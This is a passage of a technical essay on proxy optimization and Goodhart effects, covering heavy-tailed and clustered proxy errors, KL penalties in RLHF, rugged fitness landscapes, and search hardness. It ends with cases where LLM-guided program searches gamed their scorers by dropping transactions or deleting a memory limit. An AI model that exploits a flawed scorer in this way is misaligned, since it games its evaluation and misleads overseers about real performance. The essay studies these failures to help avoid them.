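To find a broad error, an auditor needs to measure the true value of options that are far apart. A few measurements may be enough if the error is smooth, because each one reveals the approximate error of every option well within a correlation length of the one measured. In the essay example, comparing a few very long essays with a few short ones would expose the error much sooner than comparing thousands of pairs that differ by one sentence.

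### What averaging can remove

Someone who knows how quickly the true value and the error vary can correct the scores. If the error changes much faster than the true value, averaging the scores of neighbouring options cancels much of the error and keeps most of the true value. Gaussian-process regression calculates the best weights for this average from the two covariance functions. When the scores cover a long range densely, the result is the Wiener filter from signal processing.

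The filter treats the scores as a sum of waves of different lengths. Let S_V(s) and S_X(s) be the amounts of variance that true value and error have at a frequency of s waves per unit of distance. The best estimate of V multiplies each wave in the proxy by

S_V(s) / (S_V(s) + S_X(s)).

This is the earlier rule for dividing a score between value and error, applied to each wavelength separately. Rasmussen and Williams derive it for independent errors, whose variance is the same at every frequency. For the squared-exponential covariance in one dimension,

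S(s) = √(2π) × σ² × ℓ × exp(−2π²ℓ²s²).

In the example with a correlation of 0.98, waves longer than about 18 units are mostly true value and shorter ones are mostly error. The filter keeps 99 percent of a wave 40 units long and about a millionth of one 10 units long. If it is built from the exact covariance functions of both the true value and the error, it reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.2 to 0.07. The slope improves much more. Its typical error falls from 0.4 to about 0.015, and a short uphill step raises the true value 95 percent of the time instead of 58 percent. Once the scored points are much closer together than 0.5 units, adding more would barely improve these results, because such close neighbours have nearly the same error.

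If the error and the true value have the same correlation length, their variances are in the same proportion at every wavelength. The filter then multiplies the whole proxy by one number,

σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

With σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 0.2, that number is 0.96. The correction lowers the winner's score to its expected true value, which removes the average optimism. But it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search picks the same option and has the same regret. The pattern of scores doesn't distinguish a peak in the error from a peak in the true value.

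If the error varies more slowly than the true value, the filter does the opposite of averaging. It removes slow variation and keeps fast variation, like subtracting a trend from the data. This works only if the true value has no slow trends. In the essay example, the true value and the error both change steadily with length, and the scores show only the sum of the two trends.

The filter also assumes that error and true value are independent, which can fail when a surrogate is smoother than reality. For example, if a part breaks once it is thinner than 3 millimetres but the surrogate predicts only a gradual loss of strength, the surrogate's error jumps at 3 millimetres along with the true strength. Further smoothing can't restore the missing jump, and a search for the lightest part with enough predicted strength may choose one that breaks.

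## Heavy-tailed errors and errors that occur in clusters

Most of the calculations so far assume Gaussian errors, but other errors can behave very differently. A heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces an error much larger than all the rest, and large errors can occur in clusters even when the ordinary correlation between options is modest.

### Three limit laws for the largest value

Suppose a search examines N independent errors with the same distribution. As N grows, the largest error, suitably shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three kinds of distribution. Drees (2018), in *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index*, writes all three as a single formula for the chance that the rescaled maximum is below x:

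exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)).

The number γ depends on the tail of the errors. At γ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

| Limit law | γ | Example | Average largest of 1,000 | Average largest of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Weibull | Negative | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Gumbel | Zero | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Fréchet | Positive | Power law with α = 3, minimum 1 | 13.5 | 135 |

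In a power law, the chance that an error exceeds x falls like x^(−α). The tail index α equals 1/γ, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The largest of N errors grows like N^(1/α), so with α = 3, searching a thousand times as many options makes the largest error ten times as large.

An error X is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Every power law meets this definition, as do some distributions in the Gumbel class, such as the lognormal and those with tails like exp(−x^k) with k below 1. For this last group, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest of N errors grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/k). With k = 1/2, going from 1,000 options to a million makes the largest error about four times as large.

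Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of Dudley's entropy integral in which (ln N(ε))^(1/k) replaces √(ln N(ε)), so smoothness matters more when tails are heavy. In the earlier twenty-dimensional example, doubling the correlation length lowered the largest Gaussian error only from 9.6 to 8.0. The same doubling would roughly halve the largest error with k = 1/2. With a power law of index 3, it would divide the largest error by about 100 if the cells behave like independent options.

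### The extremal index

As before, N independent errors all stay below a level u with probability F(u)^N, where F(u) is the probability for one error. For many dependent sequences, the chance at high levels is instead close to

F(u)^(Nθ),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The largest of N dependent errors then behaves like the largest of Nθ independent ones. The statistician Ross Leadbetter made this idea precise in 1983, and θ is now known as the extremal index.

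Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index* why 1/θ is usually the mean size of a cluster. In a block of r options, the average number of errors above u is r × P(X > u), with or without clustering. That average also equals the chance that the block contains at least one such error times the mean number in blocks that do. So if large errors come in clusters of five, a block is about a fifth as likely to contain any as it would be if they were scattered.

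Leadbetter used two conditions. Condition D requires that whether any error in one stretch of options exceeds a high level is almost independent of whether any error in a distant stretch does. The equal-correlation model fails this condition because all its errors share the same part S, however far apart they are. Condition D′ rules out clusters by requiring that an error above a high level very rarely has another one close to it. Sequences that satisfy both conditions have θ = 1. Buriticá and colleagues replace D′ with a weaker condition that allows clusters but requires them to end, which keeps θ above zero.

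A simple example has θ = 1/2. Let Z_1, Z_2 and so on be independent draws from any continuous distribution, and let

X_t = max(Z_t, Z_(t+1)).

Every very large Z appears twice in a row among the X values, so the clusters have two members. If G(u) is the chance that one Z is below u and F(u) is the chance that one X is, then F(u) = G(u)², because X_t is below u only if two Z values are. The largest of X_1 to X_N is the largest of N + 1 values of Z, so it is below u with probability G(u)^(N+1), which is almost the same as F(u)^(N/2) when N is large.

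*On Maxima of Stationary Fields* (Soja-Kukieła, 2018) extends the extremal index from sequences to grids with any number of dimensions, which matters because most action spaces are not sequences. If each error X is the largest Z at the corners of a small d-dimensional cube, every large Z appears at 2^d grid points, so θ = 2^(−d). In ten dimensions, θ is about one in a thousand, even though each error depends only on its immediate surroundings.

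### Equal correlations with different extremes

The next example is a first-order autoregressive sequence, in which each error is a fraction φ of the previous one plus new independent noise:

X_t = φ × X_(t−1) + Z_t.

Whenever the noise has a finite variance, errors k steps apart have a correlation of φ^k. But the extremal index depends on the tail of the noise. With Gaussian noise, θ = 1. With power-law noise of index α and a positive φ, Buriticá and colleagues give

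θ = 1 − φ^α.

The formula follows from how a cluster ends. After a huge error, the new noise is usually negligible by comparison, so the next error is about φ times as large. It exceeds the level u only if the first error exceeded u/φ. Given that the first error exceeded u, the probability that it also exceeded u/φ is (u/φ)^(−α) / u^(−α) = φ^α. A large error is therefore the last in its cluster with probability 1 − φ^α.

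Gaussian errors behave differently because they rarely exceed a high level u by much. An error above u typically exceeds it by only about 1/u, while the drop to the next error averages about (1 − φ)u. A second error above u therefore requires another large shock, which becomes less likely as u grows.

| Noise, with φ = 0.8 | Extremal index θ | Mean cluster size | Independent errors equivalent to 1,000 |
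|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 200 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 488 |
| Power law, α = 10 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 893 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last three sequences have identical correlations at every distance. Ordinary correlation is an average over all errors, most of which are not extreme, so it does not determine whether the rare large ones occur together. A sequence with more correlation can even have less clustering. If the Z values in the moving maximum are uniform, neighbouring X values have a correlation of 0.4, and values further apart have none. A Gaussian autoregressive sequence with φ = 0.4 has the same correlation between neighbours and more at longer distances, but its extremes, unlike those of the moving maximum, do not cluster in the limit.

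Convergence to that limit can be very slow. With φ = 0.8, a Gaussian error above three standard deviations has a 28 percent chance of being followed by another. The chance is 8 percent at five standard deviations and falls to 1 percent only at about 7.6, a level exceeded by roughly one error in 70 trillion. Any search of realistic length would therefore include clusters of large Gaussian errors, even though θ = 1. A Gaussian sequence has θ = 1 as long as the correlation at distance h shrinks faster than 1/ln h, which is a weak condition.

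The slow approach also makes θ hard to measure. A common estimator splits the errors into blocks, counts the blocks that contain an error above some threshold, and divides this count by the number of errors above the threshold. Drees tried it on an autoregressive sequence with φ = 0.6 and Cauchy noise, which has a power-law tail with α = 1. The true θ for this sequence is 0.4, but the estimate kept changing with the threshold. Drees's correction combines the estimates from many thresholds, which made the result much more stable.

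### High scores when error and true value are independent

Heavy tails also change how much we can learn about true value from a high score. Suppose half of all options are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and the errors are independent of V. The table shows the chance that an option with a given score is good. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has power-law tails with α = 3.

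| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

All three errors have a scale parameter of 1. A bad option needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good one needs an error of only 9. If errors are Gaussian, an error of 9 is far more common than an error of 10, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under a power law, the two errors are about equally common, so the score is only weak evidence of whether the option is good.

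*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for independent errors and any bounded true value. As the search grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the maximum with Gaussian errors, a plateau with Laplace errors, and the average with power-law errors. With power-law errors, if the winner's expected true value is above average at some point, it must peak and then fall.

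The peak can lie beyond any practical search. In simulations with up to 512 options, Gui and colleagues found a clear decline for Student's t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512, although the theory guarantees a decline eventually. More generally, if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their winners' true values after N draws differ by at most

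1 − (1 − δ)^N

of the possible range. A defect in the top 0.01 percent of scores can change the result of a 100-option trial by at most 1 percent of the range, but that of a 10,000-option search by up to 63 percent.

Kwa and colleagues consider all options with a score above t, where the true value V can be unbounded and the error X is independent of V. In one case, X is subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. A very large sum of two such errors is almost always due to just one of them. If the tail of V is also lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, the expected true value returns to the average as t grows. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is no worse than a random choice. If instead the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t, as with Gaussian errors, the expected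 true value grows without limit as t grows, provided V has no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and true value among the selected options. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that the average amount by which they exceed a threshold is the same however high the threshold is. Once the threshold is high enough, good and bad options therefore exceed it by the same average amount, and the correlation is exactly zero. If both error and true value are Gaussian, the correlation stays positive but shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/√(ln(1/q)), where q is the fraction of top-scoring options selected.

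With power-law errors and a bounded true value, the correlation becomes negative. An error that exceeds x does so by x/(α − 1) on average. An option with true value v that passes the threshold m therefore has an average score of

m + (m − v)/(α − 1).

This is lower for better options because worse options need larger errors to pass, and larger errors overshoot by more. The correlation can reach about −0.5 when α is near 3.

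El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that power-law error can start to cause trouble when the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true value. If the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.99, that fraction is 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the tail of true value is heavy enough, the score predicts true value very well among the top-scoring options.

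### Penalties on KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the trained model close to the original. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all outputs, where P and Q are the new and original probabilities of each output.

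Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's errors follow a power law with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new model that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.15. A model that produces errors above a million in one output out of 100,000 raises the average score by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003. Almost all outputs are unchanged in both cases, so the average true value hardly improves. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 requires a divergence of at least 112.

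This proof doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

They also tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's scores on 30,000 random sequences looked approximately normal. Starling's scores also looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but were ambiguous on random sequences. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that scored high enough to outweigh the penalty. A policy that used the best result 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed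 scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they are weak evidence about outputs that neither sampling nor this search could find.

Other penalties can work when KL divergence fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for tails like exp(−x^k). Rényi divergence of order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared penalty, rises steeply when a policy makes very rare outputs common. In the power-law example, it is about 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, more extreme policy.

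Squashing scores into a fixed range also removes the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this for cases where it does not distort the goal. But it doesn't help a search that picks the highest score. As Gui and colleagues point out, such a search depends only on the ranking, which any strictly increasing transformation leaves unchanged. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore measures the tail of scores between 0 and 1 by taking the reciprocal of each score's gap to the maximum, which turns scores near 1 into large numbers. It then applies the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate how heavy a power-law tail is. The estimate is noisy if it uses only the few highest scores and biased if it uses too many.

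### Errors that depend on true value

Most of the positive results above assume that error and true value are independent, which is doubtful for real proxies. A reward model's errors are likely to be largest on strange outputs, which may also be worse than average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. They suggest this is why earlier experiments found overoptimization (the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls), even though the reward models they tested had light tails.

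A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that a little dependence between error and true value is enough to stop expected true value from growing with the score. True value, V, is Gaussian with variance 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is unbiased at every true value and perfectly accurate for the best options. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, so expected true value levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because among the mediocre options, those near V = 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, expected true value would keep growing with the score.

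Gui and colleagues prove that when the variance of Gaussian errors depends on true value, the winner's true value approaches the value with the largest variance as the search grows. If the worst options have the noisiest scores, a long enough search ends up selecting the worst options. In six simulated cases of this kind, true value ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, and the winner's true value clearly declined within 512 options in four of them. The largest decline was 1.94, which left the winner worse than a random pick. In one of the failing cases, the proxy's overall rank accuracy was still 83 percent. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

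El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls towards minus infinity as the threshold rises. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier where the true value is lower. Measuring the error's mean and variance at every true value would therefore not reveal the problem.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy and the true goal used the same formula for user satisfaction, but the proxy underestimated how quickly tastes change. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score (61,099) scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

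Besides the benign Gaussian case described earlier, Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out a heavy-tailed case in which the error depends on true value. True value V is exponential with an average of 1, and large errors are more common when V is small. For an option with true value v, the chance of an error above x is

exp(−v × (x^α − 1)), for x of at least 1.

Over all options, this gives an ordinary power law with index α. Among options with a score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about m^(−α), which falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as m rises. If the errors were independent, the average would only fall back to 1.

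Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that average true value declines faster with lighter tails. At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 if α = 2 and about 0.00000001 if α = 4. But scores above 100 are also much rarer when α = 4. The chance of a score above a threshold m is about m^(−α), roughly the same as the average true value above m. A search that keeps the top fraction q therefore gets an average true value of about q whatever α is, so the lighter tail is no worse for a given amount of search.

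*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from these results that developers should limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. It argues that nobody can state the true goal of such a system mathematically, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, and the harmful case is a plausible default. It acknowledges that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Even without knowing the tail in advance, people who can measure the true quality of individual outputs can check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than those just below them.

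Gui and colleagues did this for answers from four language models on five tasks, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. Failures in the top scores were rare, and all of them involved writing code. This is encouraging for small searches, but with only 32 answers per question, it provides little evidence about searches over thousands of answers.

### What clustering changes for a search

Clustering reduces the effective number of independent errors from N to Nθ, but it doesn't make a heavy tail light. If θ = 1/2, searching twice as many options cancels the benefit. For 1,000 errors, θ = 1/2 reduces the expected largest error by about 6 percent if the errors are Gaussian, and by 21 percent if they follow a power law with α = 3.

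The chance of finding at least one exploit can change much more. Suppose again that one option in 10,000 is an exploit. If exploits are scattered independently, a search over 1,000 options has a 9.5 percent chance of including one. If they occur in clusters of ten neighbours and the search covers 1,000 adjacent options, the chance is only about 1 percent. But when that search finds exploits, it usually finds about ten, so the average is 0.1 per search in both cases.

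Clustering lowers the chance of including an exploit only when the search examines many neighbouring options. If the search draws 1,000 options at random from a very large space, two draws rarely land in the same cluster, and the chance stays at about 9.5 percent.

Clustering makes exploits harder to avoid once a search has found one. If exploits are scattered, a person who reviews the ten highest-scoring options might find one exploit and nine sound options, but a single cluster of exploits could fill the whole list. Rejecting the top option, or correcting only its score, would then promote another exploit. Drees gives a similar example from flood control, where a basin that can hold the water from one day of extreme rain may overflow after several in a row.

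Exploits are easier to study when they occur in clusters, because an auditor who finds one knows to look nearby for the rest. An auditor who finds a scattered exploit learns little about where the others are. A search that moves step by step towards higher scores can also get from one exploit in a cluster to the others.

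## Rugged landscapes and what a local search can reach

A design with 20 on/off switches has about a million versions. Scoring every version is certain to find the largest error in the proxy, but a local search, which starts from one version and flips one switch at a time, may stop after scoring a few dozen. The proxy's largest error can therefore be much larger than the largest error the local search finds, and correlation between neighbouring options affects the two differently.

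### Fitness landscapes and the NK model

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932 to picture how populations evolve. Each genetic sequence is a location, and its height is the organism's fitness, such as its average number of offspring. Two sequences are neighbours if they differ at one site. A peak is a sequence fitter than all its neighbours. A population that changes one site at a time and only moves uphill stops at a peak, even if higher peaks exist elsewhere.

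A proxy score forms a landscape in the same way. Suppose for now that all options are equally good, so the height of the landscape is the proxy error.

Stuart Kauffman's NK model generates landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. An option has N sites, each on or off. Each site contributes a random amount to the score, which depends on the site's own state and on the states of K other sites. Flipping one site redraws K + 1 of the N contributions on average and leaves the rest unchanged. The correlation between neighbouring options is therefore

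1 − (K + 1)/N,

a result due to Weinberger. Each further random flip multiplies the correlation by roughly the same factor, so the correlation length is about N/(K + 1) flips.

With N = 20 and K = 0, the scores of neighbouring options have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation length is about 20 flips. Every switch has a better setting regardless of the others, so there is only one peak and every climb reaches it. With K = 19, each flip redraws the whole score. An option is a peak if it scores higher than its 20 neighbours, and because all 21 scores are independent, the probability of this is 1/21. The landscape therefore has 2^20/21 peaks on average, or about 50,000.

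Intermediate values of K are easiest to analyze when the sites form separate blocks of K + 1 and interact only within their block. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) gives the number of peaks for this case. Their heights follow from the expected largest of several normal draws.

| K | Correlation between neighbours | Number of peaks | Average height of a peak | Highest value |
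|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 18 | 2.68 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 809 | 2.53 | 4.14 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 8,666 | 2.24 | 4.59 |
| 19 | 0 | 49,932 | 1.89 | 4.87 |

All figures are averages for N = 20 and Gaussian contributions, and heights are in standard deviations of the score. As the landscape becomes more rugged, the largest error anywhere on it nearly doubles, but the average peak ends up lower than on the smoothest landscape.

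Other patterns of interaction give somewhat fewer peaks than blocks do. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) uses a test landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 that has 296 peaks among its 65,536 options. A fully uncorrelated landscape of that size has about 3,900.

### Why a climb stops early

An average peak in the uncorrelated landscape is only 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, because it has to be higher than its 20 neighbours rather than all of the million other options, as the highest option is.

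A climb on this landscape is also very short. Each move to a randomly chosen better neighbour typically cuts the share of options that are better still by a factor of about 2.7. Once that share falls to about 1/N, the next N neighbours are unlikely to include another improvement, so the climb lasts about ln N steps. *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (2014) gives a more precise figure of ln N + 0.099, which is 3.1 steps for N = 20. A greedy climb, which always moves to the best neighbour, takes only 1.7 steps on average.

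According to Nowak and Krug's formulas, the random climb ends about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the greedy climb about 2.3. The greedy climb scores roughly 55 options and stops at the best of them. The best of 55 options picked at random would average 2.29, so the greedy climb does no better than random sampling. No other method would do better with the same number of options on this landscape, because the scores already seen carry no information about the rest.

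Correlation between neighboring options makes climbing worthwhile. In simulations with N = 256, Nowak and Krug found that climbs ended highest when K was small but not zero. At K = 0 a climb always reaches the highest peak, but that peak is low. A little interaction between sites creates higher peaks, and the slopes still lead to them. For some values of K, climbs that took the smallest available improvement at each step ended higher than those that took the largest, although they needed far more steps.

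If K grows along with N, the average contribution per site at a typical peak falls towards that of a random option. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that landscapes with small K avoid it because they have fewer conflicting constraints.

### Rugged landscapes with uphill paths

Counting peaks can make a landscape look harder to climb than it is. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher argued against Wright that a sequence with many neighbours is unlikely to be fitter than all of them. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) shows that both were right about uncorrelated landscapes, where peaks are a small fraction of all sequences but their number still grows exponentially with the number of sites.

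Uphill paths to the top are also more common than one might expect. In a large uncorrelated landscape, a path that rises at every step almost certainly connects two options that differ at every site, provided their percentile ranks are more than 88 points apart and the path may undo earlier changes. A local search rarely follows such a path because it has no way to identify which of several uphill steps leads to the top.

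Real landscapes vary in how easily a local search can reach their high peaks. Pahujani and Krug cite a study of nine positions in a bacterial gene under antibiotic pressure, where the landscape was very rugged but its high peaks were easy to reach. Another study examined the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. Of the 1.3 trillion possible orders of those mutations, none increased binding to the human receptor at every step. The researchers concluded that Omicron had spread because it evaded immunity, so binding strength was a poor proxy for the virus's fitness, and drops in binding did not stop the virus from evolving.

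### The random energy model

The physicist Bernard Derrida studied the fully uncorrelated case in the early 1980s as a simplified model of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. In this random energy model, 2^N options have independent Gaussian scores. With a variance of N, the expected number of options that score about xN is, apart from slowly varying factors,

2^N × e^(−x²N/2) = e^(N(ln 2 − x²/2)).

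This number grows exponentially with N if x is below √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, and shrinks to zero if x is above it. The highest score is therefore about 1.18N, or √(2 ln 2^N) standard deviations, which is the usual leading-order formula for the largest of 2^N independent draws.

Finding a score of xN takes roughly e^(x²N/2) attempts. Reaching half the maximum score takes about 2^(N/4) attempts, which is more than 33 million when N = 100. Reaching the maximum for the same N takes about 2^100 attempts.

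The model also has a freezing transition. Suppose that a search picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β means stronger selection. A typical picked option has the value of x that maximizes

ln 2 − x²/2 + βx.

The solution is x = β until β reaches 1.18. Beyond that point, no higher-scoring options remain, and a handful of top options receive nearly all the probability. *The Generalized Random Energy Model and its Application to the Statistical Physics* (Merhav, 2007) derives the same result in terms of energy and temperature. *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (Levien and GrandPre, 2026) finds this transition in a simple regression model that combines many random scores with a softmax, which weights them by the same exponential formula.

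For a million options, freezing occurs when β is about 5.3 per standard deviation of the score. At half that β, the picked option scores 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the probability is spread over about 30,000 options. The highest-scoring option has only about a 1 percent chance of being picked, so if it is an exploit, softer selection makes it much less dangerous. Once β passes the freezing point, the outcome depends almost entirely on the few highest scores.

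### Hierarchical correlation can make the largest error easy to find

Real options usually share parts. The continuous random energy model represents this with a tree. Each option is a sequence of N yes-or-no choices, and each choice adds to the score a random amount that depends on all the choices so far. The scores of two options that agree on their first tN choices have a covariance of N × A(t), where A rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1.

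Addario-Berry and Maillard (2018), in *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models*, determined exactly how high a fast search can get. If a(t) is the rate at which A rises, the threshold is x*N, where

x* = √(2 ln 2) × ∫ √a(t) dt,

and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Below the threshold, a simple method works in time proportional to N. It looks a fixed number of choices ahead, moves to the best partial option it finds, and repeats. Above the threshold, every possible algorithm needs exponentially many scores. A fast search can get arbitrarily close to the maximum only if A is concave, which means that earlier choices account for at least as much of the variation as later ones.

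| Source of the variation in scores | Highest score, divided by N | Score a fast search can reach, divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts from every choice | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 80% from the first half of the choices | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 80% from the second half | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| All from the last quarter | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Independent options | 1.18 | 0 |

When every choice matters equally, the highest score among the correlated options is the same to leading order as among independent ones, but a fast search can now find it. With 100 choices, simply taking the better of two continuations each time requires 200 scores and reaches 5.64 standard deviations on average. The best of 200 independent options would average only 2.75, and it would take tens of millions of independent options to average 5.64.

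If these scores are errors, correlation has made the proxy more dangerous to search. It has barely reduced the largest error that exists, but a simple search now quickly finds an error that no search could find without correlation. This is consistent with the earlier result that correlation lowers the expected largest Gaussian error, because that result concerns a search that scores every option.

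The method above requires scoring unfinished options, as a writer might have each paragraph graded before starting the next. Addario-Berry and Maillard also sketch a version that scores only complete options, which takes time proportional to N².

### The overlap gap property

Many other random problems have a gap between the best option that exists and the best that any known fast algorithm finds. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, gives the example of a club with n members in which any two are friends with probability one half. For large n, the largest group of mutual friends has about 2 log₂ n members. In 1976, Richard Karp presented a simple algorithm that finds a group about half that size. As of January 2025, nobody had found a fast algorithm that does better.

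The overlap gap property helps explain such failures. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal options are either very similar or very different. A search that takes small steps and stays among near-optimal options can't get from one such option to a very different one.

Stronger versions of the property also prevent stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly, from finding near-optimal options. If we replaced the data little by little until they were entirely new, a stable algorithm's output would have to move gradually from one near-optimal option to an unrelated one. Along the way, its similarity to the first option would take intermediate values that the property forbids. This argument doesn't apply to unstable algorithms.

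If a proxy had an overlap gap, a local search could settle in one group of high-scoring options and never reach the exploits in another. A search that started elsewhere or made larger changes could still reach them. Whether a particular proxy has such a gap has to be tested empirically.

### Comparing four kinds of search

Suppose one option in a million is an exploit. 1,000 random draws have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, whatever the surrounding scores. If the exploit is an isolated spike, a hill-climbing search can find it only after reaching one of its neighbours. But if the error rises steadily towards the exploit from 5 percent of all starting points, a single climb from a random start has a 5 percent chance of reaching it, and ten such climbs have a 40 percent chance. Gradient searches can reach the errors of image classifiers in a few steps for a related reason.

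Smoothing a rugged score, as some protein designers do, therefore removes narrow exploits but can also lead a search towards any broad ones that remain.

A search can avoid getting stuck by changing several sites at once. On the uncorrelated landscape with 20 sites, flipping up to three at a time gives each option 1,350 neighbours instead of 20. The number of peaks falls from about 50,000 to 776, and their average height rises from 1.89 to 3.33 standard deviations. However, checking all the neighbours then means scoring 1,350 options. If a step can change any number of sites, the search is the same as random sampling.

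Evolutionary search keeps a population of options, copies the highest-scoring ones with changes, and discards the worst. It climbs from many starting points at once.

| Search | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | As good as any other method (proved) | The chance that one draw is an exploit depends only on how common exploits are (proved) |
| Hill climbing | Stops within a few steps at a modest peak (proved) | Can reach very large errors quickly (proved for some models, inferred for real proxies) |
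| Large steps | Higher peaks at a higher cost per step (proved) | Can jump between distant exploits but follows gentle slopes less closely (inferred) |
| Evolutionary search | No better than random sampling (proved) | Spreads and refines an exploit once it has found one (documented cases) |

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared evolutionary search with random sampling on real programs. In evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly edited the best programs found so far. In random sampling, it wrote 8,000 programs from scratch. With equal computing budgets and invalid programs removed, three evolutionary methods beat sampling by at most 5 percent on four of five tasks, and by 23 to 28 percent on the fifth, a geometry problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that the geometry problem has a long path of improvements, so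 editing a good program keeps improving it. The advantage also depended on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by more than 50 percent on one of the tasks that had been close.

### Program searches that exploited their scorers

One task in that study was to schedule 300 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them and scored 21,277, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400. The scorer measured throughput without checking that the schedule was complete, so leaving out transactions raised the score.

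The search found this exploit in three of 120 runs, and selection then spread it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. None of the 8,000 programs written from scratch came close to that score, but this doesn't show that evolution was better at discovering the exploit. Evolution found it three times in about 24,000 proposals, and at that rate 8,000 independent attempts would miss it 37 percent of the time. The spread of the exploit after its discovery is the clearer difference between the two methods.

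Oved and colleagues checked 118 winning programs from searches that used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, and all of them scheduled every transaction. The scorer had the same flaw, so whether a search reaches an exploit depends partly on which changes its language model tends to make.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit one small edit away from a legitimate program. The researchers were evolving programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. At step 1,264, an edit deleted the short section of code that limited how much the program kept. The program then kept everything, so the language model answered questions well and the program got a falsely high score.

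This was possible because the evaluator did not check how much memory the program had kept, and the editing software allowed changes outside the section that was supposed to be editable. The instructions to the language model did not include that limit. Poudel and colleagues responded by rejecting, rather than scoring, any program that kept the wrong amount of memory.

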